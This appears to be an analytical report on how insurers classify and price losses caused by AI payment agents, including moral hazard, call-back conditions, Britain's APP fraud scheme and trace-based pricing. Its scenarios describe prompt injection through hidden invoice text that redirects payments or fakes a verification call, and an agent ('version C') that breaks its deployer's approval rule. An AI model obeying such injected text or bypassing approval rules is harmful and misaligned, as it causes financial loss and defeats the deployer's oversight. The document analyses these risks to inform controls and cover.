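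Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions said some insurers may treat a loss as outside cyber insurance when an agent "acting as designed" makes a costly autonomous decision. She was describing how insurers might classify the loss, not quoting a policy term. Her example is close to version C, where all the systems worked and the company lost money because of the agent's decision.

Whether an agent acted "as designed" would be a poor test for a policy to use. The developer designed the agent to choose its own steps, but the deployer told it to obtain two approvals before paying. In version C, the agent acted as the developer designed it but against the deployer's instructions. An insurer using this test would need to specify whose design counts, which is much the same problem as deciding whose authority counts.

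### Counting what insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to measure the whole market. They listed 55 AI threats, such as prompt injection and rogue agents, and compared each with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six traditional kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using AI models to help find sources, and discussed any disagreements.

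| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share where insurers take a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% figure doesn't mean that insurers cover half of all AI losses. More than half of the items counted were affirmative products, and the count gives a small specialist policy the same weight as the whole cyber insurance market. Some threats, such as direct and indirect prompt injection, also overlap heavily.

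The researchers also generally coded a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, so they call their total an upper bound. Coalition's AI cyber endorsement is coded as affirmatively covering 41 of the 55 threats, but the endorsement in the Barton-upon-Humber policy still requires a failure of security. The count of exclusions may be too low, because the researchers coded Verisk's generative AI exclusion as applying to only three threats, while acknowledging that a broad reading of "arising out of" would catch many more.

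The study is more useful for showing which threats insurers have concentrated on. A companion paper matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively cover model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as conditions change, although it had no recorded incidents. Three affirmatively cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Neither paper has data on insurance claims, so they cannot show which products pay out.

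### Which wordings remove the question of authorisation

| Wording | What decides the claim | Does authorisation still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent crime policy | Fraud, and often an unauthorised transfer or a deceived person | Yes |
| Coalition: AI security event | A failure of security with a listed result | Yes, mainly in deciding whether security failed |
| Coalition: security and systems failure cover for an outage | An unplanned disruption | Rarely |
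| Armilla and AIUC | Someone's claim over an AI error or failure | It returns as a dispute over what the agent should have done |
| Munich Re | Performance below the guaranteed standard | Apparently not |
| Verisk and Berkley exclusions | A connection between the claim and AI | No, because the insurer refuses cover either way |
| QBE's LLMjacking sublimit | A break-in to use the model | Yes |

Whether a clause about "agent failure" applies still depends on what the agent was supposed to do. If the agent in version C had paid the bill from a client's account, the firm and its insurer would argue about what its instructions allowed, just as they would under a clause about unauthorised use.

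Munich Re's approach avoids this because the parties agree on a measurable standard before the loss. Combined cover for security and systems failures also works well, because it pays the same amount for an outage whatever the cause. An exclusion also applies whether or not the act was authorised, but it leads to new disputes over what counts as AI and whether the AI contributed to the harm.

None of these products clearly covers the $400,000 in version C. An insurer could write a clause covering money that an AI agent pays out in breach of a specific written rule, even without fraud or a security failure. The claim would still depend on whether the payment was authorised, but the policy would name the document used to decide that.

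## How classification changes the incentive to deploy and control agents

A company that can pass a loss on to its insurer has less reason to spend money preventing it. Economists call this moral hazard. Even a careful, honest finance director will buy fewer safeguards if the insurer bears most of the losses they would prevent. Because classification decides how much the insurer pays, it affects which safeguards are worth buying.

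### A $2,000 control

In version B, hidden text in an invoice deceives the company's AI agent. Suppose the company could buy software that checks each account number against the supplier's past payments. The software costs $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $400,000 loss from 2% to 1%. It therefore saves the company 1% of whatever part of the loss it would bear itself:

- With no cover, the company bears $400,000, so the software saves it $4,000 a year.
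- Under deception cover, it bears $300,000, so the software saves it $3,000.
- Under computer fraud cover, it bears only the $50,000 retention, so the software saves it $500.

The software is worth its price to the company with no cover or with deception cover, but not with computer fraud cover. It prevents $4,000 of expected loss in all three cases, but under computer fraud cover the insurer receives $3,500 of that benefit. The company would then gain by buying the software if the insurer cut the premium by more than $1,500 when it was installed.

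The company may not know in advance which cover will apply. If it expects a 40% chance of computer fraud cover and a 60% chance of deception cover, its expected share of the loss is $200,000, and the software saves exactly what it costs. If the chance of computer fraud cover is higher than 40%, the company is better off without the software.

These figures leave out harm the policy does not pay for, such as weeks of disruption. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such harm still gives people who insure their own losses a reason to take care.

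### Replacing the clerk and removing the approver

Classification can also affect whether a company uses an agent at all. A clerk with a 2% yearly chance of causing the loss in version A costs the company $6,000 a year in expected losses, because it recovers only $100,000. An agent with the same chance of causing the loss in version B would cost it $1,000 a year if computer fraud cover applied. With that cover, the company would be worse off using the agent only if the agent were more than six times as likely as the clerk to cause the loss. If a court found no cover, an agent with a 2% chance of causing the loss would cost the company $8,000 a year.

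A similar problem arises when an employee approves the agent's payments. Her review prevents some frauds, but the ones she misses have deceived a person, so they fall under the smaller deception cover and cost the company more.

Suppose her review halves the chance of loss from 2% to 1%. The company expects to bear $3,000 a year with her and, if computer fraud cover applies, $1,000 without her. Removing her would then save the company $2,000 a year even if her time were free, but it would double the total expected loss from $4,000 to $8,000.

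The company would need to be confident of its claim, though. If it would otherwise get deception cover, removing her makes financial sense only if the chance of getting the larger computer fraud cover exceeds 60%. If it would otherwise get nothing, the chance must exceed about 71%. No court has ruled on such a claim, so a company would be unwise to assume its chances are that high.

The approver's wages probably matter more than classification. Half an hour each working day at $40 an hour comes to about $5,000 a year, so many companies would remove a routine approver whatever their insurance covered. Classification matters most for reviews that take little time, such as a check on the few payments each month that go to a new account, and unfortunately these are among the most useful reviews.

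### Permissions as a coverage choice

Broad permissions help an insurer argue that the company authorised its agent's payments, so the company has a reason to narrow those permissions, for example by allowing payments only to accounts on an approved list. Under the specimen policy, narrower permissions could allow the company to recover $350,000 instead of nothing, provided no person was misled.

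This incentive usually favours safety, but a company can benefit from written limits as well as enforced ones. A payment system that rejects unlisted accounts stops most misdirected payments. Writing the same limit into the agent's instructions takes almost no effort and may fail against prompt injection, but it still helps the company argue that the payment was unauthorised. A company that cared only about its insurance claim could therefore write strict instructions and leave the agent with broad technical permissions.

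Insurers can ask for enforced limits instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing non-public data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The agent in version B has all three, because it reads outsiders' invoices, can see the company's accounts and sends payments. To comply, the company could let the agent read invoices and propose payments, and have separate software with fixed rules pay only accounts already on file. The agent then couldn't send the money even if it obeyed the hidden command.

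In version C, where the agent breaks an approval rule and no fraudster is involved, the crime policy pays nothing, so a control that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would save the company the full $4,000 a year. Moral hazard from crime cover is weakest for misaligned agents because the policy covers so little of the loss they cause.

### Whether companies would respond

Few companies are likely to redesign their payment systems in response to *Ernst & Haas*, because the amounts in these examples are small beside the savings from automation and the law is uncertain. Many policyholders also don't know how their policies classify fraud until they claim, so the classification can't influence their decisions before then. DeField and colleagues report that many are surprised to find such losses only partly covered, or not covered at all.

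Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who accepted monitoring by their insurer for a possible discount became 30% safer. People who buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they are cautious people. But some studies of pollution insurance found that cover for small, frequent releases was sometimes followed by more pollution, while cover for catastrophic ones seemed to reduce it. These findings show that insurance can change how people and companies behave, but not how a deployer would respond to a disputed definition in a crime policy.

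Large companies with specialist brokers are the most likely to notice the definitions. For other companies, classification will probably affect the design of agents mainly through what insurers ask on application forms and require in policies.

### Call-back and verification conditions

An insurer can counter moral hazard by making cover conditional on the policyholder using a control. DeField and colleagues report that some policies require employees to confirm a change of bank details through a separate call or email. Insurers also often require particular verification methods before a transfer. A company may lose its cover if it skips the check or if it did not follow a procedure described in its application.

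Suppose the insurer pays nothing unless the company has the $2,000 control. Without the control, the company faces a 2% chance of bearing the full $400,000, an expected cost of $8,000. With it, the expected cost is $3,000 under deception cover or $500 under computer fraud cover. The condition therefore makes the control much more valuable:

| Cover | Yearly value of the control if cover does not depend on it | Yearly value if cover depends on it |
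|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Deception | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Computer fraud | $500 | $7,500 |

However, a company that forgets one call can lose cover under a strict condition, just as a company with no procedure would. Companies buy deception cover partly because employees make mistakes, so a condition that removes cover after any mistake makes the policy worth much less.

Conditions written for employees also fit AI agents badly. If a policy requires an employee to confirm new bank details and an agent confirms them instead, the insurer can argue that the company did not meet the condition. The company could reply that its employees used software to make the check, but getting the wording changed before a loss would be safer.

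The check must also be independent of the agent. An agent might take the phone number from the fraudster's message, as Apache's employee did when she rang the number on a forged letterhead. A fraudster could also use hidden text to instruct the agent to record a call that never took place. A better control would hold any payment to a new account until a person or separate system had confirmed it, using contact details the company had before the invoice arrived.

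The parties can also dispute whether the condition requiring a check was triggered. In version B, the hidden text redirects one payment without changing the supplier's record, so the company could argue that a condition about "changes in banking details" did not apply. An insurer that wants the check made should require it for every payment to an account the company has not used before.

A call-back condition can also reduce the policyholder's cover. If an employee makes the call and an impostor convinces her that the new account is genuine, the loss falls under the deception cover and its lower limit, just as it does when she approves the payment on screen. An insurer could prevent this by agreeing that a required check will not move a loss to that limit.

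Companies must keep their application answers up to date too. A company might truthfully tell its insurer in January that staff verify every change of account, then give the job to an agent in June. If it repeated the January answer at renewal, it would be making a false statement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, and that an annual form records only how a system worked on one date.

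### When insurers reduce losses

Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, argues that insurance can reduce harm overall if insurers prevent more losses than their cover causes through moral hazard. Insurers can inspect policyholders, refuse bad risks, adjust premiums and fund safety research. But they can improve on an uninsured company's decisions only if something was already distorting those decisions. For example, the company might be too poor to pay for the harm it could cause, or competition might push it to release products too early.

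Specialist insurers and policyholder-owned mutuals tend to prevent losses better than general insurers. Insurers also work harder at prevention when a few large policies expose them to catastrophic losses, because they cannot safely wait for claims data. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Clear, strict liability also encourages prevention, since it leaves insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvring.

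Trout therefore proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against specified catastrophes for at least about $2 billion. The developers could not meet the requirement through insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company.

Crime cover for a deployer meets few of these conditions. Its limits are far smaller, and a criminal often causes the loss, which Trout says makes prevention harder for insurers. The argument also mainly concerns harm to others. A company that pays its own $400,000 loss already has the right incentive to buy the $2,000 control. Insurance can weaken or restore that incentive, but an insurer can improve on it only if it knows something the company does not. An insurer that had handled many claims involving AI agents might know which controls work, but few such claims exist yet.

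*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose corresponding author is also Trout, is more ambitious. It argues that by 2030 large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents, provided that insurers share incident data, agree on standards and test agents repeatedly. It recommends making payouts depend on continued good practice, under standards that change with the technology. It also favours larger discounts for stronger safeguards. For example, a prompt injection defence that separates instructions from data by design should earn a larger discount than a filter that a creative attacker might get past.

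The report says that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. In the computer fraud example, a 25% discount would reach the necessary $1,500 only if the premium were at least $6,000. Competition can also weaken security requirements, because an insurer that asks for fewer controls may win customers from a stricter one. According to the report, earlier agreement on minimum requirements might have spread multi-factor authentication sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

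The evidence that cyber insurers have improved security is weaker than this programme needs. The report points to differences in loss ratios, which compare claims and related costs with premiums. The best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 29%. During the ransomware surge, the gap between the best-performing and worst-performing quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The report attributes this partly to some insurers selecting customers better and helping them with security. But an insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges more or attracts customers who were already careful.

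A survey of German businesses has the same problem. Cyber losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have slowed the rise, or better-protected companies may have been more likely to buy it.

The report acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical. Schwarcz and Wolff, two of the critics Trout cites, found that insurers sometimes help companies limit liability after a breach by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. This can reduce the insurer's costs without making anyone safer. It would be especially unhelpful with AI agents, because a deployer may need that information to prove its own claim and prevent another loss. Cyber insurers have probably helped spread some basic controls, but these studies do not establish how much harm this prevented.

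### Britain's reimbursement of authorised payments

Britain has tested what happens when someone other than the payer bears the cost of an authorised payment. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives a customer into telling their bank to send money. Fiona Philipp and her husband lost £700,000 in 2018 when fraudsters persuaded them to make two transfers from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates, according to Linklaters' *The Supreme Court weighs in on bank liability for APP fraud*.

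In July 2023, the UK Supreme Court rejected Philipp's argument that Barclays should have protected her from her own instructions. Mishcon de Reya's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) explains that an existing duty on banks can apply when a customer's agent gives the instruction, but not when the customer gives it personally. Travers Smith reports that the court still let her pursue a claim that Barclays was too slow in trying to recall the money.

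Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse many fraud victims who authorised the payments themselves. The requirement, which replaced a voluntary code, covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 a claim. Firms may deduct an excess of up to £100, and the firm that receives the money bears half the cost. Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who did not take enough care. The scheme excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

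The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned an evaluation of the scheme's first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The value of these frauds was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not reduce them.

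The pattern suggests liability changed the firms' behaviour. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code told the evaluators that the new requirement was "the main driver" of its investment in fraud controls. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Unusually high fraud rates might also have fallen without the scheme.

Victims recovered 65% of all their losses by value, up from 54%. The regulator reports a higher figure because it counts only claims that qualify. Firms repaid 88% of losses on those claims, or £316 million, in the scheme's first 18 months (PSR, 2026).

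The evaluation estimated that prevention and administration cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million reduction in fraud. But some criminals may have moved to payments outside the scheme. Annual losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, the extra losses would cancel more than half of the reduction.

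Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. The PSR reported that firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but that low rate is weak evidence against moral hazard because firms told the evaluators that the standard of care was hard to apply. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, and those who did not know about it are unlikely to have taken more risks because of it.

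The British results do not mean that a broad reading of computer fraud cover would reduce fraud. Payment firms could respond to their new liability by monitoring transactions, delaying payments and closing fraudsters' accounts. But a crime insurer usually learns of a payment only when the company makes a claim, so moving $250,000 of a loss from the company to its insurer would reduce fraud only if the insurer then got companies to use better controls.

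In July 2026 the British government consulted on whether the rules on consent and unauthorised payments need to change for AI agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons says the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority its user gave it. The reimbursement scheme protects a consumer whom a fraudster has deceived into authorising a payment. If the fraudster deceives only the consumer's agent, a payment firm could argue that the consumer authorised the payment in advance and was never deceived. On that view, neither the scheme nor the rules on unauthorised payments would protect the consumer.

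## How classification changes the price of cover

An insurer sets its premium before it knows whether a loss will happen or which part of the policy would apply. In version B, where hidden text in an invoice deceives an AI agent, the specimen policy could pay $350,000, $100,000 or nothing for the same $400,000 loss. The premium therefore has to reflect doubt about how the law would classify the loss, as well as the risk of fraud.

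### The parts of a premium

In simplified form:

Premium = (yearly chance of a loss × expected payout) + expenses + loading

Expenses include commission, staff and claims handling. The loading compensates the insurer for uncertainty and for holding capital, the money it keeps available for a year much worse than average.

The expected payout depends on how a court would classify the loss:

Expected payout = (chance of computer fraud cover × $350,000) + (chance of deception cover × $100,000) + (chance of no cover × $0)

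Suppose the insurer's lawyers put these chances at 30%, 50% and 20%. The figures are illustrative, since no court has ruled on such a claim. With these chances, the expected payout is $155,000. If the yearly chance of a loss is 2%, claims cost the insurer an average of $3,100 a year.

| Expected classification | Expected payout | Yearly cost before expenses and loading |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly computer fraud | $350,000 | $7,000 |
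| Certainly deception | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Certainly no cover | $0 | $0 |
| 30% computer fraud, 50% deception, 20% no cover | $155,000 | $3,100 |

If the lawyers moved ten percentage points from deception to computer fraud, the yearly cost would rise by $500. An increase in the chance of fraud from 2% to about 2.3% would have the same effect.

Legal doubt also adds expenses, because the insurer and policyholder are more likely to go to court when both have a reasonable case. If a quarter of claims led to a lawsuit that cost the insurer $100,000, the premium would have to rise by another $500 a year. Clear wording would save most of that money. It would also let the insurer offer a choice between classifying losses from a deceived agent as deception, for $2,000, or as computer fraud, for $7,000, plus expenses and loading in either case.

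### Adverse selection

An insurer that can't distinguish safe customers from risky ones has to charge them all the same premium. The safe customers may find it too high and leave, which raises the average cost of insuring those who remain and pushes the premium up. Economists call this adverse selection.

Classification can make customers' expected payouts differ by more than their chances of a loss do. Suppose two companies use the same agent. The first has an employee approve the agent's actions, which halves the chance of a loss from 2% to 1%. Any fraud she misses falls under deception cover, and the expected payout is $1,000 a year. The second company has no approver, and if computer fraud cover applies, its expected payout is $7,000 a year. An insurer that considered only the chance of a loss would charge the second company twice as much as the first, although its expected payout is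 seven times as large.

If the insurer sold equal numbers of policies to both kinds of company at the average cost of $4,000, companies with an approver would pay four times their expected claims. Once those companies stopped buying, the insurer would have to charge the others $7,000 each.

The insurer can ask on its application form whether an employee approves payments, but other differences are harder to see. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable AI models and got very different results, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed. Human approval may also become a less reliable sign of safety. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

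### Scarce claims data

Insurers normally estimate the chance of a loss from past claims. If 1,000 companies each had a 2% chance of a loss in a given year, the insurer would usually see between 11 and 29 claims that year. A single year with 20 claims could easily come from a true risk of 1.5% or 2.5%.

More years of data may not help much, because the risk is changing and old claims may be a poor guide to current agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an agent can complete is doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

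The report recommends tests to fill the gap. Performance evaluations estimate how often an agent fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system, shows how badly it can fail. The report's pricing formula multiplies severity, probability and usage by factors for the system's features, its sector and correlated losses, then adds a profit margin. The formula has no term for which insuring agreement applies. Testers can measure how often an agent obeys hidden text, but the results won't show how a judge would interpret "a person" in a crime policy.

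Evidence about classification will probably accumulate more slowly than evidence about losses. An insurer with 20 claims might settle 19 and take one to judgment. The settlements would help it predict its costs, but they would reflect the cost of litigation and each side's fears about how a court might rule.

### Correlated losses

Selling more policies makes an insurer's results more predictable only if the losses are largely independent. With 1,000 policies and a 2% chance of a loss on each per year, independent losses produce 20 claims a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4.4. If the losses instead come from one shared flaw, with a 2% chance each year of hitting every policyholder and otherwise hitting none, the average is still 20 but the standard deviation is about 140.

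Real portfolios probably fall between these two cases. Suppose a shared flaw causes losses for half the policyholders in one year out of 200, and about 18 policyholders have a loss in any other year. The average is again about 20 losses a year, with a standard deviation of about 34.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that adding policies can't remove this kind of risk. If a shared shock has probability q and raises the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)² as the insurer sells more policies. The all-or-none example is a special case in which q is 2%, no policy has a claim without the shock, and every policy has one with it.

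Correlated losses raise the premium mainly because the insurer needs more capital to cover a bad year. At $155,000 a claim, the insurer in the all-or-none example would owe $155 million in a bad year, having collected $3.1 million towards claims. If investors wanted an 8% yearly return for keeping the difference available, each policy would cost about $12,000 more. If losses were independent, holding enough capital for a year three standard deviations worse than average would add only about $220 to each policy.

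Many AI agents could plausibly share the same flaw because they depend on a few suppliers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injections that spread from agent to agent, though none had caused a major loss when that report appeared. The danger is limited because suppliers patch flaws quickly and many application developers keep another provider's model as a backup.

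A court ruling can also affect many claims at once, and the report lists changes in legal doctrine among the sources of correlated loss. It attributes the near-collapse of some American liability insurance markets in the 1980s partly to such changes.

Suppose all 1,000 policies use the same ambiguous definition. If courts classified each claim separately, with the 30%, 50% and 20% chances above, yearly payouts would average $3.1 million with a standard deviation of about $0.9 million. If one ruling settled every claim, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be about $2.8 million. Selling more policies with that definition would not spread the legal risk. Selling them in several states would help, because one state's ruling does not bind another's courts. The insurer could raise premiums after a bad ruling, but not on policies it had already sold.

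### Limits, single events and reinsurance

Insurers can limit correlated losses by capping each policy or by excluding the shared cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends, for now, excluding losses from failures of the underlying model. It warns that this exclusion is hard to enforce without logs that distinguish the model's failures from the deployer's mistakes. The exclusion could also create a new dispute in version B, because the insurer could argue that obeying hidden text was a model failure.

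The definition of a single event matters as well. Suppose one hidden instruction causes an agent to make 40 payments of $30,000, for a total loss of $1.2 million. Under the specimen policy, the payout would depend on both the classification and the count:

| Cover | If the payments are one loss | If they are 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and funds transfer fraud | $1,150,000 | $0 |
| Deception | $100,000 | $200,000, unless a yearly cap applies |

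If each of the 40 payments counts as a separate loss, the company recovers nothing under computer fraud cover, because each payment is smaller than the $50,000 retention. Under deception cover, each payment exceeds the $25,000 retention by $5,000. An insurer would therefore want to count one loss under deception cover and 40 under computer fraud cover.

Courts often use time and place to decide whether losses should be grouped together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers this a poor test for digital losses. It notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. It suggests that policies specify what unites a series of AI losses, such as a single faulty dataset. For payment fraud, the policy could name a single hidden instruction.

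Insurers can also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of premiums and claims. Under aggregate excess-of-loss cover, the reinsurer starts paying when the insurer's total claims for the year pass an agreed amount. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends both while claims data are limited.

A 50% quota share would halve the insurer's expected payouts and its worst year, but the worst year would be just as large relative to the premiums it keeps. Aggregate cover deals with that problem more directly. Neither removes the risk, because the same flaw or ruling may affect all the insurers that a reinsurer covers. Zhu reports that many cyber quota shares closely follow the original policy's wording, so the reinsurer probably faces the same legal doubt.

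### Pricing an agent's actions

Xu and colleagues propose setting a price for each task an agent performs. They combine information about the customer and the task with the agent's *trace*, a log of its actions and messages. Their method has three steps:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a financial transaction.
2. Fixed rules score the action's irreversibility, its possible reach, the agent's uncertainty, its timing, and how clearly the log would link the agent to a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so reading a file scores zero.
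3. The rules convert the scores into a chance of loss, then use the customer's assets and the policy's terms to calculate the expected claim.

The formula in the third step is:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

p is the chance of a loss, v is how well the log supports the claim, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. E is the average over possible losses. The premium is the expected claim plus a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

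In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything, and the database update creates most of the risk. The rules give a 22.1% chance of loss on a stake of $29,200, for an expected loss of $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. The premium is $12,324, which is 1.05 × $6,453, plus 0.3 × $18,327, plus $50 for administration. Few customers would pay that to protect $29,200, but the same score could be used to stop the agent for review before it updated the database.

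The paper tests the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs. It checks its categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents and uses 31 public events to set a plausible scale for losses.

In the simulation, a single price for every use of a model differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from the logs reduced the error to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000. As low-risk customers left, the price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial ones.

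On the real logs, more accurate premiums did not prevent losses. Using the scores to decide when to intervene reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while intervening in 18.8% of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers gave similar protection but intervened in 51.3% of tasks.

Accurate pricing also did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. With the tail charge at 0.3, as in the database example, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulations. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

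The $569 error is weaker evidence than it appears because the simulation generated its logs from the same hidden chance of failure that the method then tried to estimate. On 5,000 real coding logs, the score predicted only modestly well whether the agent failed its task (0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but does not confirm the dollar amounts. The researchers present the results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as final insurance rates.

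This method bases the price on the agent's behaviour, not on the legal classification. The factor v comes closest to reflecting the classification, but it measures whether the log can be used to prove that the agent caused the loss. The formula also assumes a single deductible and limit. The paper suggests excluding losses from prompt injection unless the customer followed specified security controls, which could leave the company in version B without cover.

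An insurer could include classification in the formula by calculating the payout under each insuring agreement, using that agreement's deductible and limit, and weighting each result by its probability. For a $400,000 loss under the specimen policy, this gives the same $155,000 as before. The agent's log could help set the weights by showing whether an employee approved the payment, but the insurer would still need a lawyer's estimate of how likely a court is to treat deceiving software as misleading a person.

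### Pricing from scenarios

Zhu offers a framework for insurers that do not yet have enough data for such calculations, but computes no prices. An underwriter lists what the agent is allowed to do, assesses the controls on it, and identifies possible losses. The underwriter then estimates the severity of those losses from similar claims in other kinds of insurance, and maps the suppliers that policyholders share.

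In this framework, an agent's permissions matter more than the company's revenue. An agent that can start payments should cost more to insure than a closely supervised research assistant, even if both use the same model. For version B, the underwriter would note that the agent can change bank details and pay suppliers, then look for approval steps and defences against prompt injection.

Underwriters using the framework classify the loss without noticing when they choose similar claims to estimate its severity. Past social engineering claims would suggest a small payout, because that cover often has a $100,000 limit, while computer fraud claims would suggest a much larger one. Underwriters who choose one set over the other assume an answer to the legal question of how the loss should be classified, without pricing the chance that the answer is wrong.

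Zhu instead tries to reduce the legal doubt through policy wording. One model clause provides that a prompt injection loss "shall not be excluded solely because no unauthorized network access occurred". The clause would help the company in version B against one of the insurer's arguments, but it would not settle whether the policy pays $350,000 or $100,000. Zhu advises coordinating the clause with the crime and funds transfer wording, which would have to settle that question.

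Another model clause covers an AI action that "materially departs from intended performance" and causes a covered loss. That wording could describe the agent's action in version C, where it evades an approval rule, but the policy would also have to treat the $400,000 as a covered loss. For losses with several causes, Zhu proposes a separate limit for AI and rules for dividing the loss between kinds of cover. If these clauses worked, the insurer could use a classification probability close to 0% or 100%.

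Zhu also recommends that insurers record AI-specific causes, such as prompt injection, from the first claims onwards. If they classify these claims under general cyber or professional liability, they will lose the data they need for pricing. They should also record which insuring agreement paid and whether a person approved the transaction, since the cause alone would not explain why two similar losses produced different payouts.

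### Current prices

PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that stand-alone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These ranges span very different companies and risks, so they do not give a useful rate per dollar of cover.

In November 2026, Cowbell, the defendant in *Perry & Perry*, announced a stand-alone liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (*Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, Insurance Journal, 2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the policy is for situations outside standard cyber and general liability cover. However, prices for liability policies do not show what an insurer would charge to replace money that a company's own agent sends to a fraudster.

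Most insurers do not yet charge separately for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI. A company with such a policy could replace a clerk with an agent and pay the same premium. If the yearly chance of fraud stayed at 2%, the insurer's expected payout would rise from $2,000 to $3,100 under the illustrative probabilities, or to $7,000 if courts settled that computer fraud cover applies.
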